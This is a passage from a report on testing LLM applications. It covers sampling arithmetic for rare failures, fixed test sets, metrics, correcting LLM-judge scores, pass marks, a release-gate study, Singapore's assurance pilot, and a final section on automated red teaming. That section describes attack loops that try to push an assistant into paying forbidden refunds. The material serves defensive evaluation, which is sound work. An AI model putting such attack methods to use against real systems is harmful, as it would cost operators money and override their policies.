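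Human checking in this survey also includes experts approving an agent's actions in live use, which is more a safeguard than a test. The interviews are more informative about testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. With all three methods, teams find a failure only after a user has encountered it. One obstacle to building a benchmark was time, since some teams in fields without public data needed months to collect and label examples.

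van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees built LLM products in fields such as health care, law and education, at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

| Practice | People who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 |
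| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

A vibe check means trying out the product and judging it by feel. Only three interviewees could explain with any clarity what they did during one. Automated tests were about as common as vibe checks, but nobody had made them as reliable as they wanted. These counts come from open-ended interviews, so someone who didn't mention a practice may still follow it.

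The same paper cites earlier research at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there put 76.6% of their effort into manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Heavy reliance on manual work therefore occurs at large companies too.

A third study, *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025), analysed 99 individual reports by third-year undergraduates, whose 21 teams had each built an application around an LLM for a software course. The most common approach was exploratory testing, in which students tried different inputs with a stated goal or plan. Ad hoc testing, the second most common, was mostly spontaneous, and students typically kept no notes and could not repeat their steps.

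Many of the students tested ad hoc even though they had learned about scripted and automated testing in the same course and their grades depended partly on testing, so ignorance of the alternatives can't be the whole explanation. The paper doesn't give counts, and students may test differently from professionals.

None of these researchers measured how many faults the teams missed. For rare failures, simple arithmetic gives an idea.

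### Too few inputs

Suppose an application fails on a share p of requests, and a tester tries n requests drawn independently from those that users send. The chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The table applies the formula to test sets of these sizes and to some much larger ones.

| Failure rate | Number of tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
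|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 39% |
| 1% | 200 | 87% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 95% |
| 0.01% | about 92,000 | 99.99% |

If the shop's assistant gets one refund request in a hundred wrong, a tester who tries 50 will probably see no errors. Fifty correct answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 5.8%.

At a million requests a day, even a failure rate of 0.01% means 100 failures daily. That rate would be harmless for clumsy greetings but not for leaked addresses.

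According to IMDA's kit, roughly 10,000 prompts per risk would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. By the formula, 10,000 prompts give only 63% confidence, and 99.99% requires about nine times as many prompts.

IMDA's source is AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which covers the 17-application pilot in Singapore. The figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, who doesn't explain how he got it. He may have divided 1 by 0.01%, which gives 10,000, the number of tests that would produce one failure on average at that failure rate. Ten thousand tests give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure only if its rate is about 0.09% or higher.

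Correcting the mistake strengthens Mohiuddin and IMDA's point that nobody can find rare failures by brute force. At a minute per answer, one person would need more than 1,500 hours to read 92,000 answers. In the pilot, most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two firms used tens or hundreds of thousands.

The formula also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only four out of five failures, the chance of catching a 1% failure in 200 tests falls from 87% to 80%.

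A more serious problem is that testers assume their inputs resemble what users send. Suppose all the shop's wrong refunds involve orders that arrived in two parcels. A tester who never thinks of such an order won't find the failure, however many tests they run.

### Right once, but not every time

Trying each input once also gives too favourable a picture. Besides varying from run to run, a model can get a question right in one form and wrong in a slightly different one. Kelly and colleagues used 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the image.

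On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time (0.97^16 = 0.61). The actual drop was smaller, again because errors clustered on certain questions. Small differences between models still grow quickly when every try must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to succeed.

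Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six recorded runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question exposes intermittent failures, but a tester can find a consistent failure only by asking that particular question.

A tester who tries only one variant of a question can easily pick one that doesn't reveal the failure. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any failure had failures on just one of their four variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three in only 11 of 324 tries combined. A tester who picked one of those three would have seen a failure rate of about 3% instead of 72%.

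Reliability also depends on the type of input. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. The nine best models got 83% to 97% of text-only families right on all 16 tries, but only 64% to 89% of families with images. If customers can send the shop photos of broken goods, a tester who only types questions will overestimate how reliable the assistant is.

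These percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary application fails, because the researchers tested models on their own and kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. But an ad hoc tester who tries one wording once is relying on whichever of these measures makes a model look best.

### No record to compare after a change

Suppose the shop rewrites its system prompt, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A tester tries 50 questions before the change and 50 different ones afterwards. About 39% of the time, the tester will see the same number of errors or fewer after the change, and may conclude that the new prompt is fine.

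If the tester asked the same questions both times, they could compare the answers one by one and would not mistake a harder set of questions for a worse assistant. But this works only if someone kept the first set of questions and answers. The students Magalhaes and colleagues studied often tested ad hoc because they had just changed something, which is when an earlier record would have been most useful.

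Without a record of a failure, other people may also be unable to reproduce it. One student wrote that a teammate could not easily re-create some bugs in the model's responses. Only six of the 19 professionals whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described documenting and sharing their methods, and one said that "people are not used to documenting things".

Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that a team can fix what it finds. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because they couldn't tell which part of the product was at fault. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap". One team measured how well the retrieved documents supported its product's answers. When an interviewee asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, the developers had no answer beyond watching for trends.

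This gap affects both formal scores and informal impressions, so it isn't a reason to avoid measuring. Logs of retrieved documents and tool calls can at least narrow down the cause.

Another interviewee said that when the team finds problems late in development, it goes live anyway and promises to fix them later. Some of those problems never get fixed.

### Testers try what they can imagine

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a paper on vibe testing, points out that testers work on different tasks and judge the answers from their own perspectives. Two people can therefore check the same application carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

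The developers in van der Maden and colleagues' study found it hard to imagine what users would ask. Some tested only the "happy path", where the user behaves as the designer expected. The shop's engineers might test a polite refund request that gives an order number and describes the damage, while a real customer might send three half-finished messages, forget the order number and mention halfway through that the parcel was a gift.

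Asking harder questions doesn't necessarily solve this, because people and models find different things hard. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 questions, then chose a final set from these and tested the models on it. People did worst on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76% correct) and best on questions about images (84%). The models did best on mathematics and procedures (98%) and worst on images (83%). Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages.

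The pattern was similar in narrower categories, where the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which models struggled with. A developer who picks questions that seem difficult may therefore choose ones the model handles well and skip easy-looking ones it gets wrong.

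Testers can also misjudge answers they do see. One interviewee described user sessions in which technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result. In another case, a team was happy with its chatbot's tone until a younger Black woman tried it and found it patronising. More tests by the same team would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Failures late in a conversation

Many testers start a new chat for each question, while customers continue in the same one. In a refund dispute, a customer might give an order number in the first message, switch to a different item in the fifth and start arguing in the tenth. The assistant has to keep track of these changes and still refuse a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

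The chance of a failure grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of containing an error, a three-reply test would contain at least one error 6% of the time, and a 20-reply conversation 33% of the time. The risk may be higher in real conversations, because a mistake stays in the model's input for later replies.

Long conversations also take a long time to review. Fifty conversations with 20 replies each contain 1,000 replies, and a reviewer often can't judge the last reply in a conversation without reading the earlier ones. Some failures depend on time as well as length. The Claude Code bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who asked questions without a break would never have triggered it.

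A fixed set of single questions also misses failures that appear only over several turns. IMDA says such sets are less suited to extended conversations, and recommends probing with changing inputs to find out whether safeguards weaken as the conversation continues.

Developers can also limit how many steps an agent takes before a person checks its work, which gives that person a chance to stop errors early. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

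### What people do better than automated tests

Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to LLMs, whereas other researchers treat the reliance on manual testing as a stage that teams will leave behind once they have better metrics. Public benchmarks reveal little about one company's task, and there is often no single correct answer, since users can reasonably disagree about what makes a good reply. One interviewee called vibe checks "irreplaceable".

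The evidence for this comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work. The researchers didn't compare the faults found by vibe checks with those found by formal tests, so they can't show how well vibe checks work. Their argument is a good reason to keep human judgement, but not to leave it unrecorded. One interviewee, who designed a creative writing assistant, tried the same prompt for different characters and scored each result in a large spreadsheet. The scores were subjective, but they let her compare prompts.

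Experts can also tell which mistakes matter. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where getting the number of polyps wrong may make the whole summary useless. A doctor would know this, but a standard score may give every fact the same weight unless someone adjusts it.

People can also notice harms that nobody thought to test for. The woman who found the chatbot patronising didn't need a criterion for patronising replies, whereas an automated test would have needed one written in advance. This is probably the best reason to have people from outside the team try an application before launch. Teams also need people to check whether their automated graders are scoring answers correctly.

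The main drawback is that experts are expensive. AI Verify Foundation warns that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing will take. One interviewee also said that internal testers find the work boring.

People also make mistakes. Individuals correctly answered 90.8% of the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept for their final set, and the researchers attributed all the wrong answers to human error rather than unclear questions. Three out of four people missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, a task from the larger set. Reviewing a model's answers is a different task, but comparing order numbers or adding up refunds requires the same kind of attention.

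After launch, reviewers can read a random sample of real conversations. This removes one weakness of ad hoc testing, because customers rather than testers choose the inputs. However, the team may have to remove personal details first, and AI Verify Foundation notes that some applications don't keep detailed enough records. Sampling also works much better for common failures than for rare ones. A reviewer who reads 200 random answers a week has an 87% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of answers, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.01%. At a million requests a day, the rarer failure would happen about 700 times in that week.

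## Automated tests with fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a stored collection of inputs, with criteria for acceptable answers, that a team reruns after each change. A grader (a rule, a person or another model) scores the answers. Because the inputs stay the same, the team can change one line of the system prompt, rerun the set and see which answers got worse.

IMDA's Starter Kit covers the whole procedure, from collecting inputs to deciding whether to launch. The team should know which risks it wants to test before starting.

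### Building the test set

Test inputs should resemble what the application will receive in production. IMDA gives the example of a medical documentation tool, which testers should try on realistic clinical notes rather than multiple-choice questions. A good test set includes the most common requests and those where a mistake would be harmful, such as questions about drug doses.

The test set should also include requests that the application ought to decline. The most revealing ones are close to the application's subject, such as asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

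A team can get its inputs from several places:

| Source | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Ready to run; allows comparison with other applications | Rarely matches one company's documents and rules |
| Past records | Real requests in users' own words | Experts may have to label them, and someone has to remove personal details |
| Questions a model writes from the company's documents | Thousands of questions quickly, with answers attached | May be tidier than what users send |
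| Questions experts write | Can cover costly mistakes that haven't happened yet | Slow and expensive |

Most teams will need a mixture of questions written by models and by people. Model-written questions cost little, but a model that writes a question from a passage may reuse the passage's wording. The document search then finds the passage more easily than it would for a customer who calls a refund "getting my money back".

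### Choosing a metric

A metric defines what the test measures. The simplest is an exact match with a stored answer, which works for a yes or no, a category or an order number. For longer answers, some metrics count the words that the answer shares with a reference text. These take little compute, but they penalise a correct paraphrase because "sofa" doesn't match "couch". Metrics that compare meaning handle paraphrases better, but they need a model to do the comparison and are harder to interpret.

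IMDA suggests splitting answers with several facts into separate claims. Suppose the correct reply to a refund question contains five facts, including a 14-day deadline and who pays the postage. A shop's assistant makes four claims, and three of them are correct. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 3/4, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the required facts that it gave, is 3/5, or 60%.

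IMDA says a question-answering application may reasonably put precision first, since users can ask a follow-up question if something is missing. That works for questions about opening hours, but a customer who is never told about the 14-day deadline won't know to ask about it.

When a test has no stored answer, for instance because the policy changes often, the team can measure grounding, the share of claims that the source documents support. A summary that copies its source word for word would score perfectly on grounding and completeness, so IMDA suggests also measuring the summary's length relative to the source.

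Using several metrics together can reveal more than using a single metric. The developers of GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments, used word overlap to check legal phrasing and a claim-based score to check facts. People then read the summaries to look for subtler errors.

### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Advantages | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cheap; gives the same result every time | Misses paraphrases, unusual spellings and anything that depends on context |
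| General model with written criteria | Can judge open-ended answers in large numbers | Can be lenient, inconsistent between runs and biased towards longer answers |
| Model fine-tuned for one kind of judgement | More consistent, and closer to a specific standard | Needs training data; may do badly on anything else |

Rules are the best choice wherever they work. The shop can use a rule to check that a refund equals the price on the order, and use a model only for questions a rule can't answer, such as whether a reply was rude.

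General models have other weaknesses as graders. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) cites findings that they are sensitive to the length and complexity of their instructions, and lenient even when asked to reason step by step. When they compare two answers, the order can affect the result, so testers can run each comparison in both orders. Testers can also have the grader write its own answer first and use it as a reference, but this helps only if that answer is right.

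A grader may also favour answers from its own model family. A PwC partner raises this risk in a guest article for AI Verify Foundation, but says the firm has not observed it in its own assessments so far.

### Why most flagged answers can be good ones

Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are bad. The grader catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. For 10,000 answers, the results are:

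| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 5.85% of answers, nearly six times the true failure rate, and only about 15% of the flagged answers are bad. Good answers are so common that a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

This grader is still useful for selecting answers for staff to review. By reading the 585 flagged answers, about 6% of the total, staff would find 90 of the 100 bad ones. The grader is much worse at measuring how common bad answers are. If their share doubled to 2%, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%, which a team could easily mistake for random variation.

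To check a grader, people label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The team then calculates the share of bad answers that the grader flags and the share of good answers that it passes. Overall agreement is a poor substitute because, if 99% of the answers are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with people on 99% of the sample and flag none of the bad answers.

### Correcting the grader's score

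With those two figures, the team can correct the raw score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 formula for medical screening tests. If a is the share of good answers that the grader passes, b is the share of bad answers that it flags, and θ is the true share of good answers, the raw pass rate p is:

p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b)

The first term is the good answers that pass, and the second is the bad answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives:

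θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the shop's case, this is (0.9415 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.99, which is the correct figure.

In practice, a and b are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad answers to estimate a and b, and the shop then tests 1,000 answers with this grader. The 95% interval for the true share of good answers runs from 94.5% to 100%, so the share of bad answers could be anywhere from almost none to about 5%.

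Testing a million answers would raise the lower end only to 95.0%. Labelling 1,000 good answers instead of 100 would raise it to 96.6%, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the grader flags good answers. Under the paper's rule for dividing up the labels, the shop would label only about nine bad answers for every 100 good ones, which helps because bad answers are hard to find when they are 1% of the total.

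A simpler alternative is for people to grade a random sample themselves. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it needs to be right about 85% of the time when half the answers are bad, and about 99% of the time when 1% are bad. The shop's grader is well below 99%, so human grading would give the shop a better estimate of its failure rate.

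None of the seven graders on this scale qualified on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where users vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Whether a grader qualifies therefore also depends on the task.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the tested answers as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between two models can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

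The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by a + b − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and this greatly magnified small errors. A different method, which relies mainly on human labels and uses the grader to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Fiedler advises reporting a and b with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor. If the shop changes its model, it should label some of the new model's answers before trusting the old correction.

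### Setting the pass mark

The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results. IMDA distinguishes between absolute marks and comparative ones.

An absolute threshold suits failures that the organisation can't accept at any frequency. The law may also require a specific threshold. For illegal content or advice on self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing zero failures on the test set. An application that meets this limit could still fail in production, because a few hundred test questions can easily miss a rare failure.

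For other failures, the team can compare the application with something else:

- **Staff who do the same job.** This makes sense when the application replaces their work, but somebody has to measure how often they make mistakes.
- **Similar applications.** Customers may expect the same quality, but few companies publish comparable scores.
- **The underlying model.** The finished application should be at least as safe as the model it is built on.
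- **The previous version.** The data are already there, but a series of small declines can add up if each one looks like chance.

A team with nothing to compare against can run a small trial and base its pass mark on the results. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. Litmus's developers accept some failures because most users are not determined attackers, but they investigate every failure on high-stakes topics, whatever the overall score.

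### Running output tests

The team runs output tests once all the filters and other safeguards are in place, so that the results reflect what users will get.

One way to test for bias is to change a single detail that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's gender in a triage request, and see whether the recommendation changes. The result is easy to interpret because everything else stays the same. Another way is to compare error rates between groups over many cases, which can reveal a pattern that no single pair of inputs would show.

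The team should also test whether the assistant refuses too often, because one that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured how many of its refusals were to requests it should have answered.

### Running component tests

IMDA compares retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to an open-book exam. When an answer is wrong, the application either retrieved the wrong text or misinterpreted the right text. But the model may also answer correctly from its training, without needing the retrieved text.

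The same can happen with the shop's assistant. Many shops offer refunds within 30 days, so the model may give the right deadline from its training data even though the search returned an irrelevant page. Or the search may return last year's policy, which happens to have the same deadline. An output test passes both answers. If the shop then shortens the deadline to 14 days, the assistant may keep telling customers they have 30 days.

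To find such faults, the team records which passages the search retrieved for each question and compares them with the passages it should have retrieved. If three passages were relevant and the search returned five, including two of the three, its precision is 40% and its recall is 67%. IMDA advises looking at recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant text but can't use a passage they never received. A separate grounding test checks the answer against whatever the search returned. Together, the two tests narrow down the fault:

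| Passages retrieved | Answer grounded in them? | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | The application worked as intended |
| Right | No | The model ignored or misread the passages |
| Wrong | Yes | The model relied on the wrong document |
| Wrong | No | The model answered from memory or made something up |

In the last two cases, the answer can still be correct. Deciding which passages were the right ones is the difficult part, especially when several documents contain the same information.

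Teams can use KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's GovTech agency, to check whether a model still answers a question when the information it needs has been removed. If the shop's assistant confidently states the refund deadline when its policy document is missing, it isn't relying on the document.

Filters also need their own tests. A filter can miss an attack by not recognising it, or by recognising it but scoring it just below the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix the second fault but would also block more harmless messages.

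### Repeating runs and calculating an interval

Suppose the assistant answers 190 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 95%, the shop would need about 197 correct answers.

Running the same 200 questions again shows only how the application varies on those questions. If five runs score 94%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 96%, the interval for their average is about 94.1% to 95.9%. Although this interval looks much more precise, the wider one is a better guide to how the application will handle the other questions customers ask.

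Repeated test runs still help find intermittent failures. If results vary a lot, IMDA suggests lowering the temperature or making the system prompt more specific.

### Deciding whether to launch

The team compares the results with the pass marks, but IMDA warns against relying on that comparison alone. An application can pass with 99% accuracy even if the other 1% of answers are dangerous. The team should break the scores down, for example by medical field or type of attack, and read the failures. Two unsafe answers may have different causes, and sometimes the grader is wrong. A small trial run can reveal a faulty grader before the full test.

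The team can then either launch, or fix the problems and test again, or change the pass mark. IMDA allows teams to raise or lower the pass mark after a test if they have evidence and record their reasons. For example, the shop might accept a higher rate of clumsy replies if staff review them before they go out.

After launch, a smaller test set is enough for routine checks, but teams should rerun the full set when the model, system prompt or connected software changes. They should also add questions based on users' complaints, which often involve something the original set didn't cover.

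### The test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant

Singapore Airlines has an assistant on its public website that uses the company's own documents to answer travel questions. IMDA worked with the airline and the testing firm Resaro to have the assistant tested independently, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method. After considering five types of risk and the existing safeguards, the testers focused on wrong and incomplete answers, because bad information about travel requirements could cost a passenger money.

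The test set had 2,800 questions. A model generated about two-thirds of them. The rest came from the airline's internal tests and were altered, for example with misspellings or synonyms.

1. A model split each of the assistant's answers, and each reference answer, into claims.
2. A grader model checked whether the reference answer supported each of the assistant's claims. This gave the precision.
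3. The grader checked whether each claim in the reference answer appeared in the assistant's answer. This gave the recall.
4. The testers combined the two into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
5. They tested the components separately, measuring whether the search had found the right documents and whether the answers were grounded in them.

The testers compared the results for altered and unaltered questions. If the search did much worse on misspelt questions, for example, the airline would know to improve the search rather than the model.

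The published account describes the method but gives no scores, so it doesn't show how reliable the assistant was. The method gave every claim the same weight, so a wrong visa rule counted no more than a wrong detail about a lounge. Resaro lists weighting the claims and running each question several times as future improvements.

### A release gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for an eight-agent marketing assistant. The assistant was used internally and had not yet launched to customers. Each time engineers merged a change into the main version of the code, software ran the test set and calculated five scores.

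| Criterion | Pass mark | Results over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Response time (95% of answers are faster) | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers citing a source when they need one | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

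The gate passed versions that met all five marks, rejected those with any score below 70% of its mark, and sent the rest to engineers for review. The study covered 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The gate passed 36 runs, held none for review and rejected the first two, in which only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source. Without the citation criterion, both would have passed.

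This is weak evidence that the gate works. The gate stopped nothing after the second run, and the study had no customers whose experience could show whether the later versions were good. Four of the five criteria never failed. The safety score was 97% in all nine runs of the 59-question set and changed only when the test set did, so it revealed no differences between releases. The pass mark for completed tasks was also low. The assistant usually scored 92% to 95% before the study, so its score could have dropped by 12 points and still passed.

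Maiorano also checked the gate's verdicts on 60 answers, 40 passed and 20 failed. Two people and a grader model judged the answers without seeing the verdicts. The grader model rejected nine of the 40 passed answers for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off. It accepted 13 of the 20 failed answers because the gate had failed them for slowness or for using the wrong internal route, neither of which shows in the text.

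The gate agreed only slightly with one person (Cohen's kappa of 0.17) and no better than chance with the other (0.00). The two people didn't agree very well with each other either (0.36). Maiorano argues that checks on content and on the system's behaviour complement each other, which is a fair explanation for the slow answers. The invented features are harder to excuse, since a gate for an assistant like this should catch them.

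Speed is at least not an obstacle. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each additional question added about six seconds.

### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot found

In AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 16 firms tested 17 applications. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The organisers drew four lessons.

Participants found it harder to decide what to test and how to interpret the results than to run the tests. Free text makes this difficult because people have to agree on what a good summary is before they can score one.

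**Teams will probably need to build their test data.** Finding or creating suitable data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Only five used standard benchmarks, while nine used data made for the application and ten simulated unusual situations. For an assistant that helps banks investigate money laundering, testers put together 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values.

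Checking an application's intermediate steps can help locate faults. Changi General Hospital has a tool that extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient. Testers first checked the final output, then compared the extracted facts with an expert's version and ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree in ordinary code. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault must be in the later step. The intermediate checks did not need a model as a grader, but they take more work, so the organisers recommend them mainly for high-stakes uses.

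Model graders should be used with care. Nearly every tester used one, usually with people checking a sample of its scores. The organisers expect some teams to switch later to rules or smaller models, which would be cheaper and easier to understand.

The organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows which methods practitioners choose, but not which ones find the most faults.

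### How fixed test sets go wrong

**The test set can become outdated.** If the shop shortens its refund deadline and nobody updates the stored answers, the test will fail correct replies and pass wrong ones. Adding questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. In Maiorano's study, the main set grew from 59 to 133 questions, so a lower score could mean a worse assistant or a harder test. A team can avoid this by reporting scores for the old and new questions separately.

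**The team tunes the application to the test.** Engineers who fix one failed question after another will eventually pass the test, even if customers who ask slightly different questions see no improvement. Maiorano takes the falling success rate as evidence that this didn't happen, but harder new questions would lower the score even if the engineers had tuned the assistant to the old ones. A better safeguard is to keep some questions hidden from the engineers and replace each one once it has influenced a fix.

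A team that scores 93% against a pass mark of 95% can usually think of a reason to lower the mark. IMDA's rule that changes to the pass mark need evidence helps only if someone other than the team under deadline pressure judges that evidence. The pass mark for a hard limit, such as illegal content, should not be negotiable.

**The benchmark doesn't match the use.** Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model's strong public score does not guarantee that the application built on it will work. Suitable public tests are also scarce. Of the ten benchmarks that IMDA listed in January 2026, six were still in development. None covered data leakage or biased decisions, because those risks depend too much on what data each application can access and what decisions it can make. For the shop, a test of a few hundred questions based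 on its own refund disputes would probably be more useful than a high rank on any leaderboard.

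## Automated red teaming

A test set built from the shop's own refund disputes still contains only requests that somebody thought to store. In red teaming, testers probe an application and use each answer to choose the next input. In automated red teaming, software writes the inputs, usually with the help of another LLM.

### What red teaming adds to a fixed test set

A fixed test set measures harms that people have already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team also looks for harms that have no test yet. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team connected one to speech software and showed that a scammer could automate whole conversations with victims.

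Because the tester can react to each answer, red teaming also works well for testing long conversations, which a set of single questions doesn't cover. IMDA adds that red teaming can be better at finding subtle harms such as sarcasm or coded insults.

Testers can also play confused or distressed users. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. In one operation, their team played people in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. In another, the team asked an image generator for office scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying their genders. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand to look for stereotypes.

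IMDA says an organisation that lacks the resources to build a benchmark can use red teaming instead. The organisation would then be unable to compare versions of its application on a fixed set of tests, unless it stores each successful attack and runs it again.

### How the automated loop works

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a customer could talk its assistant into paying a refund that the policy forbids. An automated exercise would run as follows:

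1. The tester gives an attacking program that goal.
2. The program writes a message and sends it to the assistant.
3. The assistant answers, with all its filters and tools in place.
4. A grader scores how close the answer came to the goal.
5. The program uses the answer and the score to write its next message, or starts a new conversation.
6. The loop stops when the program reaches the goal or runs out of tries.

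Scoring attempts on a scale, rather than as pass or fail, can help the program identify which failed attempts came closest to succeeding. However, IMDA advises keeping scales simple because people find complex ones hard to apply consistently. For the refund goal, the final decision can come from a rule that checks whether the assistant sent a valid payment for an ineligible order, which avoids the errors of a model grader. The shop would need to test a copy of the assistant with a dummy payment system, since a successful attack would otherwise cost the shop money.

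The testing firm Prism Eval used automated red teaming on Changi Airport's public chatbot. Its tool wrote and refined prompts in six categories, from misinformation to violence, and a model scored how misleading or unsafe the replies were. IMDA's account gives no success rates.

### What the user of a tool supplies

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for red teaming, includes stored prompts, converters that put an input into another form, automated attack strategies, and scorers. The user still has to supply:

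- a connection to the application, which the user may have to program;
- a goal that a grader can recognise;
- a choice of strategies and scorers, with criteria for a failure;
- access to any models that will write the attacks or score the answers;
- a limit on the number of tries.

The goal needs the most thought because it has to be specific enough to score. For example, a rule can check whether the attacker managed to "get a refund for an order delivered more than 30 days ago", but "make the assistant misbehave" is too vague.

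Automated red teaming produces a set of scored conversations. IMDA lists three common ways to summarise them: the share of acceptable answers, the share of refusals, and the number of turns before the first unsafe answer. Engineers also need to know how to reproduce each failure. Microsoft's case studies record the system, the kind of user the testers played, the steps they took, the weakness they found and the harm it could cause.

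### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, including both models and complete applications. There were too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team developed PyRIT to automate some of the work. PyRIT can try more kinds of attack than manual testing and repeat each one to estimate how often it works.

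Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones that require access to the model's internals, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of an application, which a test of the model alone would miss.

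One operation found an outdated component in a video-processing application that an attacker could have exploited to reach internal systems. A loop that only sent text to a chatbot would not have found this ordinary software flaw.

The paper describes the team's experience. It doesn't report how many failures the team found per product or compare operations with and without PyRIT, so the claim that automation found important weaknesses faster depends on the team's own judgement.

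### Automated and manual attacks compared

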